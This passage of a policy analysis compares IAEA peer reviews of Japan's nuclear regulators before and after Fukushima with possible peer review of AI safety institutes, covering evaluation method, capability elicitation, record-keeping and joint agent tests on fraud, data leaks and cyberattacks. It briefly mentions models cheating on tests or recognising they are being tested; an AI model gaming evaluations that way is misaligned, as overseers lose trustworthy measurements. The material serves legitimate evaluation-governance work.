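Kenkichi Hirose, NISA's director general, hosted the review in June 2007. The final report of 20 December went to his successor, who had taken over in July and had left by July 2009. NISA had six heads between January 2001 and August 2011, about one every two years (Morimoto and Sawada, 2021, *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body*). Commissioners at the US regulator serve five-year terms, and heads of the Swedish regulator stayed seven years on average.

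This turnover may help explain why the review had so little effect, but it is not a full explanation, because the next two heads knew about the review. Both were already deputy directors general in early 2007 and are on the list of Japanese officials for the preparatory visit. A reviewer would also have had little to cite against the turnover, because the IAEA's texts had no specific provision on how to appoint a regulator's head, as Morimoto and Sawada note.

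In an article first published in Japanese after the accident, Morimoto and Sawada wrote that the government had still not applied for a follow-up mission. The next review team confirmed in 2016 that the 2007 mission "was not followed up". Neither source gives a reason. Nobody returned to check the 28 recommendations and suggestions, so there is no count of how many Japan carried out.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down after losing their cooling. Morimoto and Sawada attribute the accident mainly to poor assumptions about tsunamis and about station blackout, the loss of all AC power at a plant. Since 1977 a Japanese guide had required plants to cope with a blackout of about 30 minutes. The US began to require more in 1988, and its plants became able to cope for more than four hours. Japan considered a longer period,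 decided that its power supply was reliable enough, and left the matter to the utilities.

The two authors trace the accident to three weaknesses in regulation. NISA was slow to act on new safety issues, had no system for regularly revising old guides, and had no formal process for handling experts who disagreed with its position. The 2007 team had noticed parts of this. It wrote that NISA had no arrangements for resolving internal disputes and no formal system for staff to raise concerns, but it made no finding about either. It suggested that Japan issue standards faster but did not ask for regular revision of existing ones. It also observed that Japan tended to overlook incidents abroad until something similar happened at home, and recommended that NISA make sure operators learned from foreign plants.

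None of the 28 recommendations and suggestions mentions tsunamis or blackouts. That is not surprising, because a regulatory review does not assess the safety of individual plants, and six days would not have been enough to check flood estimates. The more serious criticism is that the team saw several weaknesses in how NISA made decisions but treated them as minor or reported them without a finding.

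The team also worried that NISA was too distant from the industry, because it often seemed to direct and overrule operators instead of listening to them. Two of the team's suggestions therefore asked for better relations and more trust between NISA and the operators. That advice may have been reasonable for inspections, where NISA checked equipment against detailed rules, but it did not fit severe accidents, where NISA left the decisions to the operators.

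The follow-up mission that never took place would have checked only the first team's findings. A team returning in 2009 or 2010 could have asked why inspectors still lacked free access and whether NISA had written its staffing plan. The only item on independence to follow up would have been a suggestion about the wording of the law. Morimoto and Sawada thought that even the stricter blackout rules they wanted might not have prevented the accident, though the operators could have responded better.

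### The new regulator and the 2016 review

Japan abolished NISA and in 2012 created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent. After a five-year transition period, NRA staff may no longer transfer to government bodies that promote nuclear energy. JNES merged into the NRA in 2014. The government also rewrote the safety rules to cover severe accidents and stronger natural hazards, and applied them to both existing and new plants.

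These changes followed the accident, and the 2007 review had not recommended most of them. It had accepted that a regulator could be part of METI, an arrangement Japan rejected after 2011. The next review team recorded the separation from METI as a good practice. It is therefore hard to credit the 2007 review with Japan's largest reform, although its report did document the unclear roles and the staffing problem.

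The government requested a second review in December 2013, and 19 regulators from 17 countries carried it out during a 12-day visit in January 2016. Its scope was much wider, covering research reactors, fuel plants, waste, radiation sources and decommissioning, but not medical uses, transport or the current work at the Fukushima site. IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) strongly praises the new legal framework but describes in detail an inspection system that had hardly changed.

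The 2007 team found the law on inspections too complicated, and the 2016 team found it "essentially the same 9 years later". The law still fixed the frequency and content of most inspections. The NRA could not start one major type, the inspection during a plant's planned outage, until the operator applied for it. Inspectors could visit at other times only because operators had agreed to it. If they saw a problem on such a visit, they needed approval from the commission or a senior manager before beginning a formal inspection.

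The reviewers also watched inspectors at work. In one control room, inspectors checked the indicators on their list but ignored the many alarms going off and what the operators were doing. At Fukushima Daiichi, inspectors measured the radiation of every container of low-level rubble, although the operator had already inspected it and a sample would have been enough. New inspectors worked under a senior colleague for up to two years, but their formal training lasted only eight days for plant-based inspectors and five for equipment inspectors. A team that had only read the rules and interviewed managers could easily have missed how inspectors used the checklists.

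Staffing came up again. The NRA had 920 full-time staff but reported in its self-assessment that it did not have enough qualified people. It was reviewing many applications to restart reactors under the new rules, and needed more specialists in severe accidents and natural hazards. The team recommended better training, job rotation and cooperation with research bodies, and suggested that the NRA make its jobs more attractive. The team also found that pressure from the restarts was drawing attention away from radiation protection, and recommended more resources for that area.

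The table follows three problems that appeared in both full reviews.

| Problem | 2007 | 2016 | Position in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' powers | Recommendation that NISA secure authority to inspect at any time | Recommendation that the government simplify the law and guarantee free access | Stronger powers for inspectors and a better inspection programme |
| Staff | Recommendation that NISA write a plan of minimum staffing | Recommendation on training and competence, suggestion on attracting staff | More resources and new programmes for training and qualification |
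| Learning from events elsewhere | Recommendation that NISA make sure operators learn from other plants, including foreign ones | Suggestion to check that lessons lead to timely measures at plants | Suggestion closed after wider reporting rules and a new screening process |

The team that returned in 2020 had 12 regulators from 11 countries. By then the government had given the NRA more resources and amended the relevant laws. The team credited the NRA with improvements in inspection, training, emergency preparedness and the regular review of its rules. It also made a new recommendation on protecting workers from radiation. Japan had added the transport of radioactive material to the scope, and the team made four recommendations and one suggestion on that subject. Three recommendations and one suggestion from 2016 remained open.

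### What a closed finding shows

A closed finding shows that the host changed an arrangement, such as a law, a procedure or a training programme, but not how much the change improved safety. For example, the 2016 team found only one case in which an event elsewhere had led Japan to change its rules or practices, and suggested that the NRA make sure such lessons produced timely measures at plants. By 2020 the NRA had widened its reporting rules, begun analysing events every week and passed the results to its inspection programme. The follow-up team closed the suggestion because of these changes, but did not list any plant that had changed its equipment or procedures as a result.

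The follow-up team also closed a recommendation based on Japan's progress, before the work was finished. In 2016 the team recommended that Japan plan for decommissioning throughout the life of nuclear and radiation facilities, and set criteria for releasing sites. The NRA introduced the planning requirement for nuclear facilities. It decided that facilities using radiation sources did not need the same treatment at the design stage, because their hazards were lower and an association already collected and disposed of the sources. The NRA was still writing the criteria for releasing sites when the team closed the recommendation.

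That was a defensible decision. The IAEA lets countries apply lighter rules to smaller hazards, and the remaining work was due in the 2020 fiscal year. But the figure of 10 out of 13 includes this recommendation, even though the NRA had left one part unfinished and declined to do another.

The counts also depend on which governments invite the reviewers back, and those that have acted on their findings have more reason to do so than those that have ignored them. Japan did not invite a follow-up to its 2007 review, so that review never entered the closure figures, though a low figure would have mattered most there. If other governments have made the same choice, the published rates are too favourable. The first invitation is also voluntary, at least outside the EU, so regulators that agree to a review may already be more willing to change than those that do not.

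Comparing the number of findings is even less useful, and Japan's reviews show why the IAEA warns against it. The 2007 team made 10 recommendations to a regulator that Japan abolished five years later, while the 2016 team made 13 to a regulator that the team considered much better. The 2016 team was larger, stayed longer and covered many more kinds of facility. For the same reason, the UK's 24 recommendations do not show that its regulator was worse than Japan's.

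There seems to be no academic study of whether regulatory reviews improve regulators or safety. Such a study would be difficult, because serious accidents are too rare to compare between reviewed and unreviewed countries, and governments choose when to invite a team. Researchers could instead compare smaller outcomes before and after each review, such as vacant posts, overdue inspections or the time a regulator takes to update its rules. Because countries had their reviews in different years, those still waiting for one could be the comparison group. The study would still have to separate the effect of a review from other events, which would be hard in Japan, where the Fukushima accident changed nearly everything about nuclear regulation at once.

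The IAEA also reviews plant operators, and it reports that they have acted on over 95% of the findings by the time of the follow-up visit. Japan has invited these teams too, beginning with the Takahama plant in 1988. But the figure is weak evidence about regulators, because an operator can usually rewrite a maintenance procedure or retrain a shift crew on its own authority and with its own money. It also knows that its national regulator may take an interest if it does not. A regulator that needs more inspectors or wider legal powers often depends on a finance ministry or parliament. The figure also counts action on findings, so it has the same limits as the closure counts for regulators.

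### Self-assessment and pressure on governments

Defenders of the reviews can reply that much of the benefit comes before the visit, when the host has to compare itself with the standards, and after it, when a regulator can use the report to get what it needs from its government. On this view, counting closed findings misses how the reviews work.

The 2016 review supports the first part of this argument. Before the reviewers arrived, the NRA had identified its shortage of qualified staff, recognised that the inspection law was too complex, and found that it lacked requirements to plan for decommissioning and criteria for releasing sites. The reviewers gave it credit for this and endorsed many of the actions it had planned. However, the NRA was a new regulator trying to restore public trust, and might have found these problems without a review. The review gave it a deadline, a set of questions,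 and the experience of regulators who had solved similar problems.

NISA had also completed a self-assessment in 2007, using the IAEA's questionnaire, and the preparatory team had checked that it was consistent and complete. The reviewers found NISA staff open and willing to learn, and NISA had already started making changes in some of the areas their recommendations covered. Yet the inspection law did not change, and the government did not invite reviewers back. A regulator can identify problems through a self-assessment, but in 2007 this was not enough to make the ministry or parliament act.

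This makes the second part of the argument, about pressure on governments, more important. In 2007 the team addressed nine of its ten recommendations to NISA, and the tenth, on the roles of NISA and the commission, named no recipient. This did not suit problems that NISA could not solve alone. Parliament had written the limits on inspections into law, and another ministry had the final say on staff numbers. On staffing, the team recommended that NISA write a plan but did not challenge the government's 5% cut.

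In 2016 the team addressed its recommendation on inspections to the government. Parliament had to change the law, and nobody had started drafting the amendment when the team visited. Four years later the follow-up team reported that the government had amended the relevant legislation and that inspectors had stronger powers. Of all the changes in Japan, this is the best evidence that a review can help a regulator get something from its government, but it is not proof, since the NRA already wanted the change and the accident had made it easier for politicians to support a stronger regulator.

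A published report can also help people outside government. In 2011, when Japan was designing its new regulator, Morimoto and Sawada pointed out that the 2007 review had been narrow and had not been followed up, and called for Japan to invite the IAEA again to restore trust. The government made the request two years later, though there is no sign that their article prompted it.

In 1992 a safety valve opened by accident at Sweden's Barsebäck plant, and the escaping steam broke loose insulation that partly blocked the intake of an emergency cooling pump. No country's safety reviews had considered this possibility. The head of the Swedish regulator, SKI, asked his government for an outside review of SKI's competence. A team that included former US officials, French and Finnish experts and specialists in aircraft safety carried it out in 1994 and 1995, more than ten years before the IAEA created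 its current review service. The team judged SKI's work to be of high quality but found that many procedures were not written down, and SKI then built a quality management system. Japan, by contrast, did not act promptly on a similar blockage abroad until its own plants showed the same risk, according to the 2007 review team.

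## Which parts of the review fit bodies that cannot license

A body without licensing power could host roughly half of a regulatory review, but it could not request only that half from the IAEA. Under the IAEA's guidelines, even a limited review must cover all ten compulsory modules, so a host without enforcement powers could not drop the enforcement module. To review each other, AI institutes would need a new service, and its designers would have to decide module by module what to keep.

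### Ten modules and three bodies

The IAEA treats Modules 1 to 4 as essential regardless of what a country has to regulate. Most of the later modules cover regulatory work such as permits and inspections.

The table applies the modules to the UK institute, which mainly tests models; Japan's institute, which mainly writes methods and guidance; and the EU AI Office, which enforces a law. A module counts as fitting a body if it covers one of the body's main areas of work, even when that work has no legal force.

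| Module | UK institute | Japan's institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Government | Yes. It has no statute, and ministers can change its remit | Yes. It comes under the economy ministry, which also promotes industry | Yes. It has powers in law, but belongs to the Commission, which also promotes AI |
| 2. Global safety regime | Yes. It coordinates the network | Yes. It is a member of the network | Yes. It is a member of the network |
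| 3. Regulator | Yes. Staffing, and its closeness to the companies whose models it tests | Yes. Staffing, and its position inside a larger IT agency | Yes. Staffing, and relations with the providers it regulates |
| 4. Management system | Yes. Its procedures for running and checking tests | Yes. Its procedures for writing and revising methods | Yes. Its procedures for handling cases |
| 5. Authorization | No. It cannot permit or forbid a model | No. Providers need no permit to put a model on the market |
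| 6. Review and assessment | Yes, adapted. It tests models, but companies owe it no proof of safety | No. It mainly writes methods for others to use | Yes. It can demand documents and evaluate models |
| 7. Inspection | No. Companies choose whether to give access | No. It has no right of access | Yes, adapted. It can demand access to a model in certain circumstances |
| 8. Enforcement | No. It has no penalties | No. It has no penalties | Yes. Fines, restrictions and recalls |
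| 9. Regulations and guides | No. It mainly produces test results, research and advice | Yes, adapted. It writes guidance that companies may ignore | Yes. It works on codes of practice for providers |
| 10. Emergency preparedness | No. It sets no rules for companies' emergency plans | No. It sets no rules for companies' emergency plans | Yes, adapted. Providers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents to it |
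| **Modules that apply** | **5** | **5** | **9** |

Counting modules understates how much of the review fits, because the modules differ in size. The four that apply to every institute contain 22 of the 36 requirements in the main standard. A few of these have no counterpart in AI, such as the one on decommissioning plants and managing radioactive waste. Others need rewording, because most institutes have no licence holders. The rest would make sense for almost any public body that depends on experts and needs some independence.

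Some of the entries are close calls. Module 9 could apply to the UK institute, which coordinates the network that has issued a first document on best practice in evaluation. Module 6 could apply to Japan's institute, since it is hard to write a good testing method without running tests. Module 10 is mainly about operators' emergency plans, but reviewers also look briefly at the regulator's own role in an emergency and whether it could fill that role. They could ask whether the UK or Japanese government would call on its institute if criminals used a model in a major cyberattack. On this more generous count, both institutes would reach seven modules.

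Even a module marked "yes", such as Module 6, can need a lot of adaptation. An applicant for a nuclear licence submits a safety case, which is a set of documents arguing that the activity is safe. The regulator checks that the information is accurate and sufficient, and that any new technical solutions have been proven by experience or testing. It must also tell applicants in advance which criteria it will use. With the UK institute, the company supplies the model, the institute produces the evidence, and the company decides how to respond. The institute keeps some of its methods secret, so the rule on disclosing criteria in advance would not carry over. The requirement to match the depth of an assessment to the size of the hazard would carry over easily, because an institute with limited staff has to choose which models to test and how thoroughly.

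Module 1 matters even for bodies without regulatory powers. Japan's AI safety institute belongs to an agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was also NISA's parent. The 2007 review team judged NISA "effectively independent" of the ministry's energy agency, which promoted nuclear power, but Japan still moved nuclear regulation out of the ministry after Fukushima. Independence matters less for the AI institute, because it does not decide whether any company may operate, but reviewers could still ask whether it would be free to publish a test result that embarrassed a Japanese developer.

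### Findings addressed to governments

A regulatory review covers the state as well as the regulator. Thirteen of the 36 requirements in the main standard, the IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016), concern the government. In the UK, the follow-up team found that some bodies could not recruit and keep enough specialists and inspectors, which was affecting their regulatory work. According to the IAEA, the team recommended pay reform where the bodies needed it to deliver their statutory remit. Such a finding is useful to a regulator that cannot raise salaries on its own authority.

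Reviewers could tell a government that its AI institute lacks powers, but the strength of that finding would depend on the standard they reviewed against. A nuclear review team can insist that a regulator be able to suspend a licence because an agreed standard requires it. No such requirement exists for AI, so a team that recommended licensing power would only be giving its opinion.

Reviewers could more easily compare an institute's means with the job its government has given it. Suppose a government tells its institute to test the most capable models before release, but companies can refuse access or hand over a model two days before launch. Reviewers could report that the institute cannot do its job on those terms, without taking a view on whether AI companies should need a licence.

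Some hosts would want that finding. A minister already planning AI legislation could cite it in support of the bill, much as the 2016 review supported changes to Japan's inspection law. In the US, the sponsor of H.R. 9363 could use it to argue for giving the institute a basis in law and a larger budget. A country still setting up its institute could use the findings to plan its next steps, as countries new to nuclear power do with Module 12.

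Other governments would refuse because they deliberately chose an institute without powers. The US institute has instructions to guard against burdensome foreign regulation, and its political superiors are unlikely to invite foreign officials who might recommend regulation at home. Even a government that takes the risks of AI seriously might hesitate if it relies on voluntary access. Companies may hand over models partly because the institute cannot punish them, and they may become less willing if they expect the reviewers to call for compulsory access.

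The policy discussions offer a way around this, because the team can't make recommendations there on a topic with no link to a safety standard. A government unsure about new powers could discuss them there and limit the formal findings to the institute's internal work. The institute would then have no written recommendation on those powers to show parliament or the finance ministry.

### The comparison with technical support organisations

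Most AI safety institutes resemble a technical support organisation more than a nuclear regulator. A technical support organisation advises a regulator, which makes the decisions. Some are part of the regulator and others are separate. Bel V, for example, carries out safety analysis and inspections for the Belgian regulator, and JNES did similar work for NISA in Japan.

Support organisations also share some worries with AI institutes. In Vienna in December 2024, experts from 87 countries discussed losing talented staff, competing for a small number of specialists and keeping up with new technologies, according to the IAEA's *Summary of the International Conference on Enhancing Nuclear Safety and Security*. They also concluded that research and transparency strengthen a support organisation's independence. An institute can do research and be transparent without any legal powers.

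The comparison is weaker in who uses the work. A support organisation works for a regulator, which can demand documents from a power plant and act on the faults the analysts find. An AI institute usually has to ask companies for access, and there may be no authority with power over models to receive its results. The UK institute comes closest to the nuclear arrangement because it passes findings to regulators, but those regulators do not license AI models. Even when the US Commerce Department used its powers to block two Anthropic models, its institute's results reportedly had little influence.

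The EU AI Office is the regulator in this comparison. The outside experts it can appoint to evaluate a model would do the work of a support organisation.

In regulatory reviews, reviewers look at support organisations mainly from the regulator's perspective. In Module 3, they check how the regulator works with its advisory bodies and support organisations, and in Module 1, whether the country has the technical services it needs. The review covers every agency with a regulatory function, so a support organisation that carries out inspections can come under Module 7. But no module is devoted to the quality of support organisations' research or analysis. The Vienna conference asked the IAEA to take support organisations' contributions into account in its peer reviews, which suggests participants thought reviewers paid too little attention to those contributions.

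The IAEA has a separate self-assessment for these bodies, but apparently no equivalent of the regulatory review. The IAEA's *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations Self Capability Assessment (TOSCA)* describes how it works. A country chooses the fields in which it needs technical support and sets targets for each. It then assesses how its support organisations are run and how well they perform, and discusses the results at a national workshop with the government, the regulator and other interested bodies. The workshop leads to an action plan, and the country should repeat the assessment from time to time. If a government asks, IAEA experts visit before the workshop and help with it.

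The IAEA first tried the method on South Africa's regulator and its support organisation. An official from the French support organisation presented the experts' evaluation of the trial, and participants discussed how to improve the questionnaire. Norway, Ghana and Armenia have also held workshops.

The self-assessment has eight parts, which the IAEA calls pillars. Four would suit AI institutes almost unchanged: role and management, capacity building and outreach, help with drafting regulatory documents, and research and development. The research pillar is a useful addition because research is a large part of what institutes do and none of the ten compulsory modules covers it. The pillars on safety assessment, operating experience and emergencies would need adapting, and the one on radiation protection would have to be dropped.

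The method's main weakness is that each country sets its own targets, so one with low ambitions could meet them all. It also relies on an IAEA technical document instead of a safety standard. The conference summary says only that the agency "may work on a safety guide" to help countries develop their support organisations. For the UK and Japanese institutes, it would make sense to take most of a review's subjects from this self-assessment and keep the outside team, agreed text and written findings of the regulatory review. The EU AI Office is similar enough to a regulator that the ordinary modules are a better starting point.

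### The IAEA's review of itself

In 2024 the IAEA showed that the review could work outside a national government. It uses radiation sources in its laboratories in Vienna, Seibersdorf and Monaco, and has an internal regulator to oversee them. Director General Rafael Grossi requested a review, which ran from 30 September to 9 October. The team consisted of ten senior regulators from ten countries, two IAEA staff members and an Austrian observer. They watched inspections at a laboratory that works on insect pests, as an ordinary team might at a power station.

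The IAEA has no parliament or national safety law, but the team still raised several points on matters that Module 1 covers. According to the IAEA, the agency needed a comprehensive safety policy and a review of whether its regulator had enough people and money. The team also asked it to consider formal arrangements to protect the regulator's independence. The regulator is on the staff of the organisation it oversees, so its position is somewhat like that of an institute inside a ministry.

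However, this regulator grants authorizations and carries out inspections. The team told it to finish its authorization procedures and develop an inspection programme, and judged its work against the IAEA standards that apply to countries. The 2024 review shows that the format can work without a state, but not without regulatory powers or an established standard.

The published account also comes from the IAEA itself, which runs the review service and had two staff members on the team, although its guidelines bar anyone from the host country from an ordinary review team. The team leader, Carl-Magnus Larsson, called the exercise "a replicable model for other organizations". He was speaking about an organisation that uses radiation, so his remark is weak evidence about bodies that test AI models.

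### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Most critics of an "IAEA for AI" have in mind the agency's safeguards work, in which inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Some proposals would have similar inspectors check AI developers or their chips. Some objections to such inspections do not apply to reviewers who visit a public body by invitation.

One objection is that the hazards of AI and nuclear technology are too different. Critics say that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses across the economy, that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that its development is fast and uncertain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists these criticisms in a review of 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Difficulty of detection is a serious problem for inspectors looking for secret projects,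 but not for a team visiting a known government office. The breadth of AI matters more, because reviewers would first have to establish which risks the institute is responsible for.

The main difficulty for peer review is that AI develops quickly, while the IAEA's cycle of full reviews and return visits is slow. The UK institute has already changed its remit, and its methods have to keep up with new models. A team that returned after four years might find that a recommendation about testing chatbots had little to do with the institute's current work.

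Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even when the two fields are not very similar. It can provide concepts, show which policies would fail in AI, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but anyone who wants to copy a procedure also has to show that it would work in the new setting. That depends more on how closely institutes resemble regulators than on how closely AI models resemble reactors.

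The lack of agreed safety requirements is a more serious objection. Wasil's *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024) notes that the bombings of the Second World War had made the danger of atomic weapons obvious, whereas experts still disagree about whether, when and how advanced AI might threaten global security. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new bodies, reports a similar criticism of plans to copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. That panel followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments, and there is much less scientific consensus on some AI risks.

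This applies to peer review as much as to inspection, because a nuclear reviewer must cite a requirement to make a recommendation. But two governments that disagree about the chance of a catastrophe could still agree that an institute should record its tests well enough for another institute to repeat them. Reviewers could then judge whether the institute tests competently, but not whether the country is adequately protected against AI risks.

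A further objection is that private companies develop most advanced AI. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assesses how feasible AI versions of 24 IAEA safeguards tools would be, without arguing for or against an IAEA for AI. She rates a public database of open information about AI development as highly feasible, because nobody would need the companies' permission to build it. She gives voluntary reporting by developers a medium rating and a required inventory of data-centre hardware a low one, because the inventory would need a central body with the power to compel companies to report.

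Her ratings suggest that borrowing is hardest where it requires authority over companies. Peer review avoids most of this problem because the reviewers and the host are both public bodies. The problem remains when reviewers ask to see test records or a model that a developer shared in confidence.

*International AI Institutions* also warns that people who take decades-old organisations as models may underestimate how much international politics has changed. Governments now often prefer to adapt existing bodies, and the US has moved towards non-binding agreements instead of treaties. This counts against a new inspectorate with treaty powers. Peer review is less affected because it can rely on invitations and an existing network.

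National rivalry affects both schemes. Wasil describes how the IAEA found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council. Sanctions and a negotiated deal followed, but the US withdrew from the deal in 2018. He concludes that enforcement depends on the support of the major powers. Peer reviewers impose no penalties that a major power could block, but a government can still stop inviting them.

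Reviewers also need a host that is willing to show them how it works. Hatz discusses Ding's 2024 study of US nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust, because each side risks revealing sensitive information. An institute faces a similar risk when it explains how it gets a model to show a dangerous ability. China is not a member of the network, which removes the most difficult case for now. But officials at the US institute may be reluctant to explain their methods to reviewers from the EU AI Office, because it regulates American companies.

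## What institutes could examine in each other, and against which standards

Because AI testing has no equivalent of the IAEA's safety requirements, reviewers visiting an AI institute would have to combine several documents, some from other fields. They could examine how the institute designs its evaluations, how well it draws out a model's full ability, and what records it keeps. The network's agreed guidance covers much of these three areas. Reviewers could also examine how the institute contains models under test, how it protects confidential access, how independent it is of developers and ministers, and what happens to its findings, but the network has no comparable text on these four.

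### The network's first best practice document

The network completed the guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), published under the initials of the network's new name, covers automated evaluations, in which a program (often another language model) grades the answers. It advises evaluators to first write down why they are testing and define the ability they want to measure. They should then choose benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and check that each one measures that ability, is neither too easy nor too hard, and is unlikely to have leaked into the model's training data. It also advises them to start with small trial runs, keep complete logs, report how uncertain the results are, and read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognised that it was being tested.

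Much of this comes from NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which the US institute released as a draft in early 2026. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March and presented the practices as voluntary. The network took its three test-design principles from the US draft: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. It also refers readers to the draft for more detail on objectives, model settings, scoring and code. In July the network was still citing the initial draft, so a review team using both texts would rely partly on an unfinished one.

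CAISI (2026) wrote in February that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of its own efforts, and that it would continue to advocate for US interests in the network. Officials at the US institute may find it easier to accept reviewers who apply a text that those officials largely wrote. But that text would be a weak test of the US institute, and other members might object to being judged against American guidance.

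Neither text creates obligations. The network's document uses "should" almost throughout, so under the nuclear rules a team could base suggestions on it but not recommendations. The members could change this by rewriting a few points with "shall". Good candidates are keeping full logs, recording the exact model version, reporting uncertainty, and never tuning a test on the tasks that produce the final score. Reviewers can check all of these from documents.

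The document's scope is a bigger problem. NAAIMES wrote it for third-party evaluators who use existing tests. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) includes organisations that assess models for governments among the intended readers, and institutes do this too. But the document does not cover building new tests or interpreting results. It also leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. These are central to the UK institute's work in particular, so the document could serve as a reference standard for its routine benchmark tests but not for its most important ones.

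The network may fill some of these gaps. Its members plan further documents, with particular attention to agents, according to the AI Security Institute. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also offers NIST the researchers' own findings on the reliability of agents.

The members have not agreed on some questions. The UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) lists eight points of consensus and five open questions. The members agreed, for example, that evaluations need clear objectives and that others should in principle be able to repeat them. They had not settled what evaluators with limited resources should prioritise, how much they should disclose, or how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. The Canadian, French and Singaporean institutes have since published their own answers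 to some of these questions. Reviewers could discuss the open questions with a host institute but could not fairly fault it for disagreeing.

### Evaluation method

To examine an institute's method, reviewers could follow one evaluation from start to finish. They should choose it themselves from a full list, so that the host cannot offer only its best work. They would ask for the written objective, the test plan, a sample of tasks, the grading instructions and the final report.

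The plan is most useful if staff wrote it before they saw any results. NAAIMES considers it best practice for colleagues to review and approve the planned experiments before staff start work with the model. This practice, called preregistration, lets reviewers see whether the institute changed what it measured after a surprising score. An institute that gets a model two days before launch may have no time to preregister, and reviewers would then learn more about its access to models than about its method.

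Reviewers should also look closely at grading. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators who use a language model as judge compare its marks with human marks on a representative sample. In the network's own tests, reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), one judge model disagreed with human annotators on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23–41%. The judges were usually more lenient. Some passed agents that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, while the human annotators counted the partial work as a failure.

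For tests outside the network's document, reviewers could use ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. It requires a laboratory to validate the methods it develops and to estimate the uncertainty of its results. It applies to any kind of test, including tests of agents, but it doesn't specify what makes an agent test good.

Even with both texts, a team might find no fault in the documentation of a test that measures the wrong thing. Only a biologist can judge whether a set of questions about viruses shows that a model could help someone make a weapon, so the team would need a specialist in the subject of the evaluation it chose. Reviewers may also overlook faults in tools they share with the host. Many evaluators use the same public benchmarks and the same software, such as Inspect, which the UK institute developed.

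### Capability elicitation

For elicitation, reviewers would ask for a record of the prompts and settings staff tried, their reasons for dropping some, how much computing they used, and whether the developer's safeguards were on. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators document all of these except the amount of computing.

It also recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets. Staff use two to five tasks to get to know the model's behaviour, 70–80% to try out prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Tuning prompts on the tasks used for the final score would make that score too high. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Reviewers could check the logs to see whether anyone had used the final set too early.

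Following this advice can make the score less precise. An institute with 100 tasks would have about 25 left for the final score. If the model passed half of them, its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more, so reviewers should not treat a different split as a fault in itself.

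Reviewers can judge how much effort the host institute put into testing a model, but not what the model could have done with more. In the network's cyber tests, doubling the number of tokens an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million, produced almost no additional successes. Two alternative prompts did no better than the original. Seah and colleagues warn that a more capable model might need the larger budget, even if an institute with these results concludes that it has found the tested model's limit.

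A small experiment during the visit would be a better check. Reviewers could suggest a setting or technique that their own institute uses, and the host could try it on tasks that neither side had used for tuning. If the score rose sharply, the host had probably underestimated the model. The reviewers would have to share their techniques, which some institutes treat as sensitive.

### Records and reproducibility

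Reviewers could pick an evaluation from the previous year and ask staff to recalculate the main score from the stored files. Staff would need the inputs and outputs of every run, the judge's marks, the model version, the provider that ran it, the settings, and the exact version of the code, all of which NAAIMES lists. It also recommends labelling each log so that a final run cannot be confused with a trial. ISO/IEC 17025 similarly requires a laboratory's records to be detailed enough for someone to repeat the work under conditions close to the original.

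*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators report enough for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. The Canadian institute accepts that evaluators should withhold some details, such as data on chemical or biological weapons. A visiting team could therefore check whether the full record exists, including the parts withheld from the public.

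The network's own report contains discrepancies of the kind such a check might find. It gives two English pass rates for the same model, 57.1% in Canada's section and 60% in France's. Both should describe the same run of 156 tasks, so the gap amounts to four or five tasks. The two institutes may have counted some unclear cases differently, or one figure may be a mistake. The report also contradicts itself on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the detailed results, higher temperatures lowered the success rate of Model E but not Model F, while the summary of findings swaps the two models. Neither discrepancy changes the main conclusions, and a reviewer with the logs could resolve both.

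Recalculating a score is easier than repeating a test. A model may give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, because of how the provider processes requests. The company may also have updated the model since the test, or withdrawn the early version that the institute tested. Reviewers can then confirm that the score follows from the logs, but not that a new test would give a similar score.

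### The joint testing exercises

Reviewing documents does not show whether two institutes would get the same result. The network has run three joint testing exercises, the last in two parts.

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | What they tested | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | Led by the US, UK and Singapore | One open model from the Llama family | Members' approaches to testing a general model | Proof of concept, for discussion at the network's first meeting |
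| Multilingual | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia in one language each | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts on five kinds of harm, in ten languages | On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable |
| Agents: fraud and data leaks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Two unnamed models, one open and one closed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Average pass rates of about 46% and 23% |
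| Agents: cybersecurity | UK, EU AI Office and Australia | Two unnamed open models | 119 tasks from two benchmarks, ten attempts at each | With the standard prompt, 67.5% and 56.5% success on the easier benchmark, 10.5% and 8.2% on the harder one |

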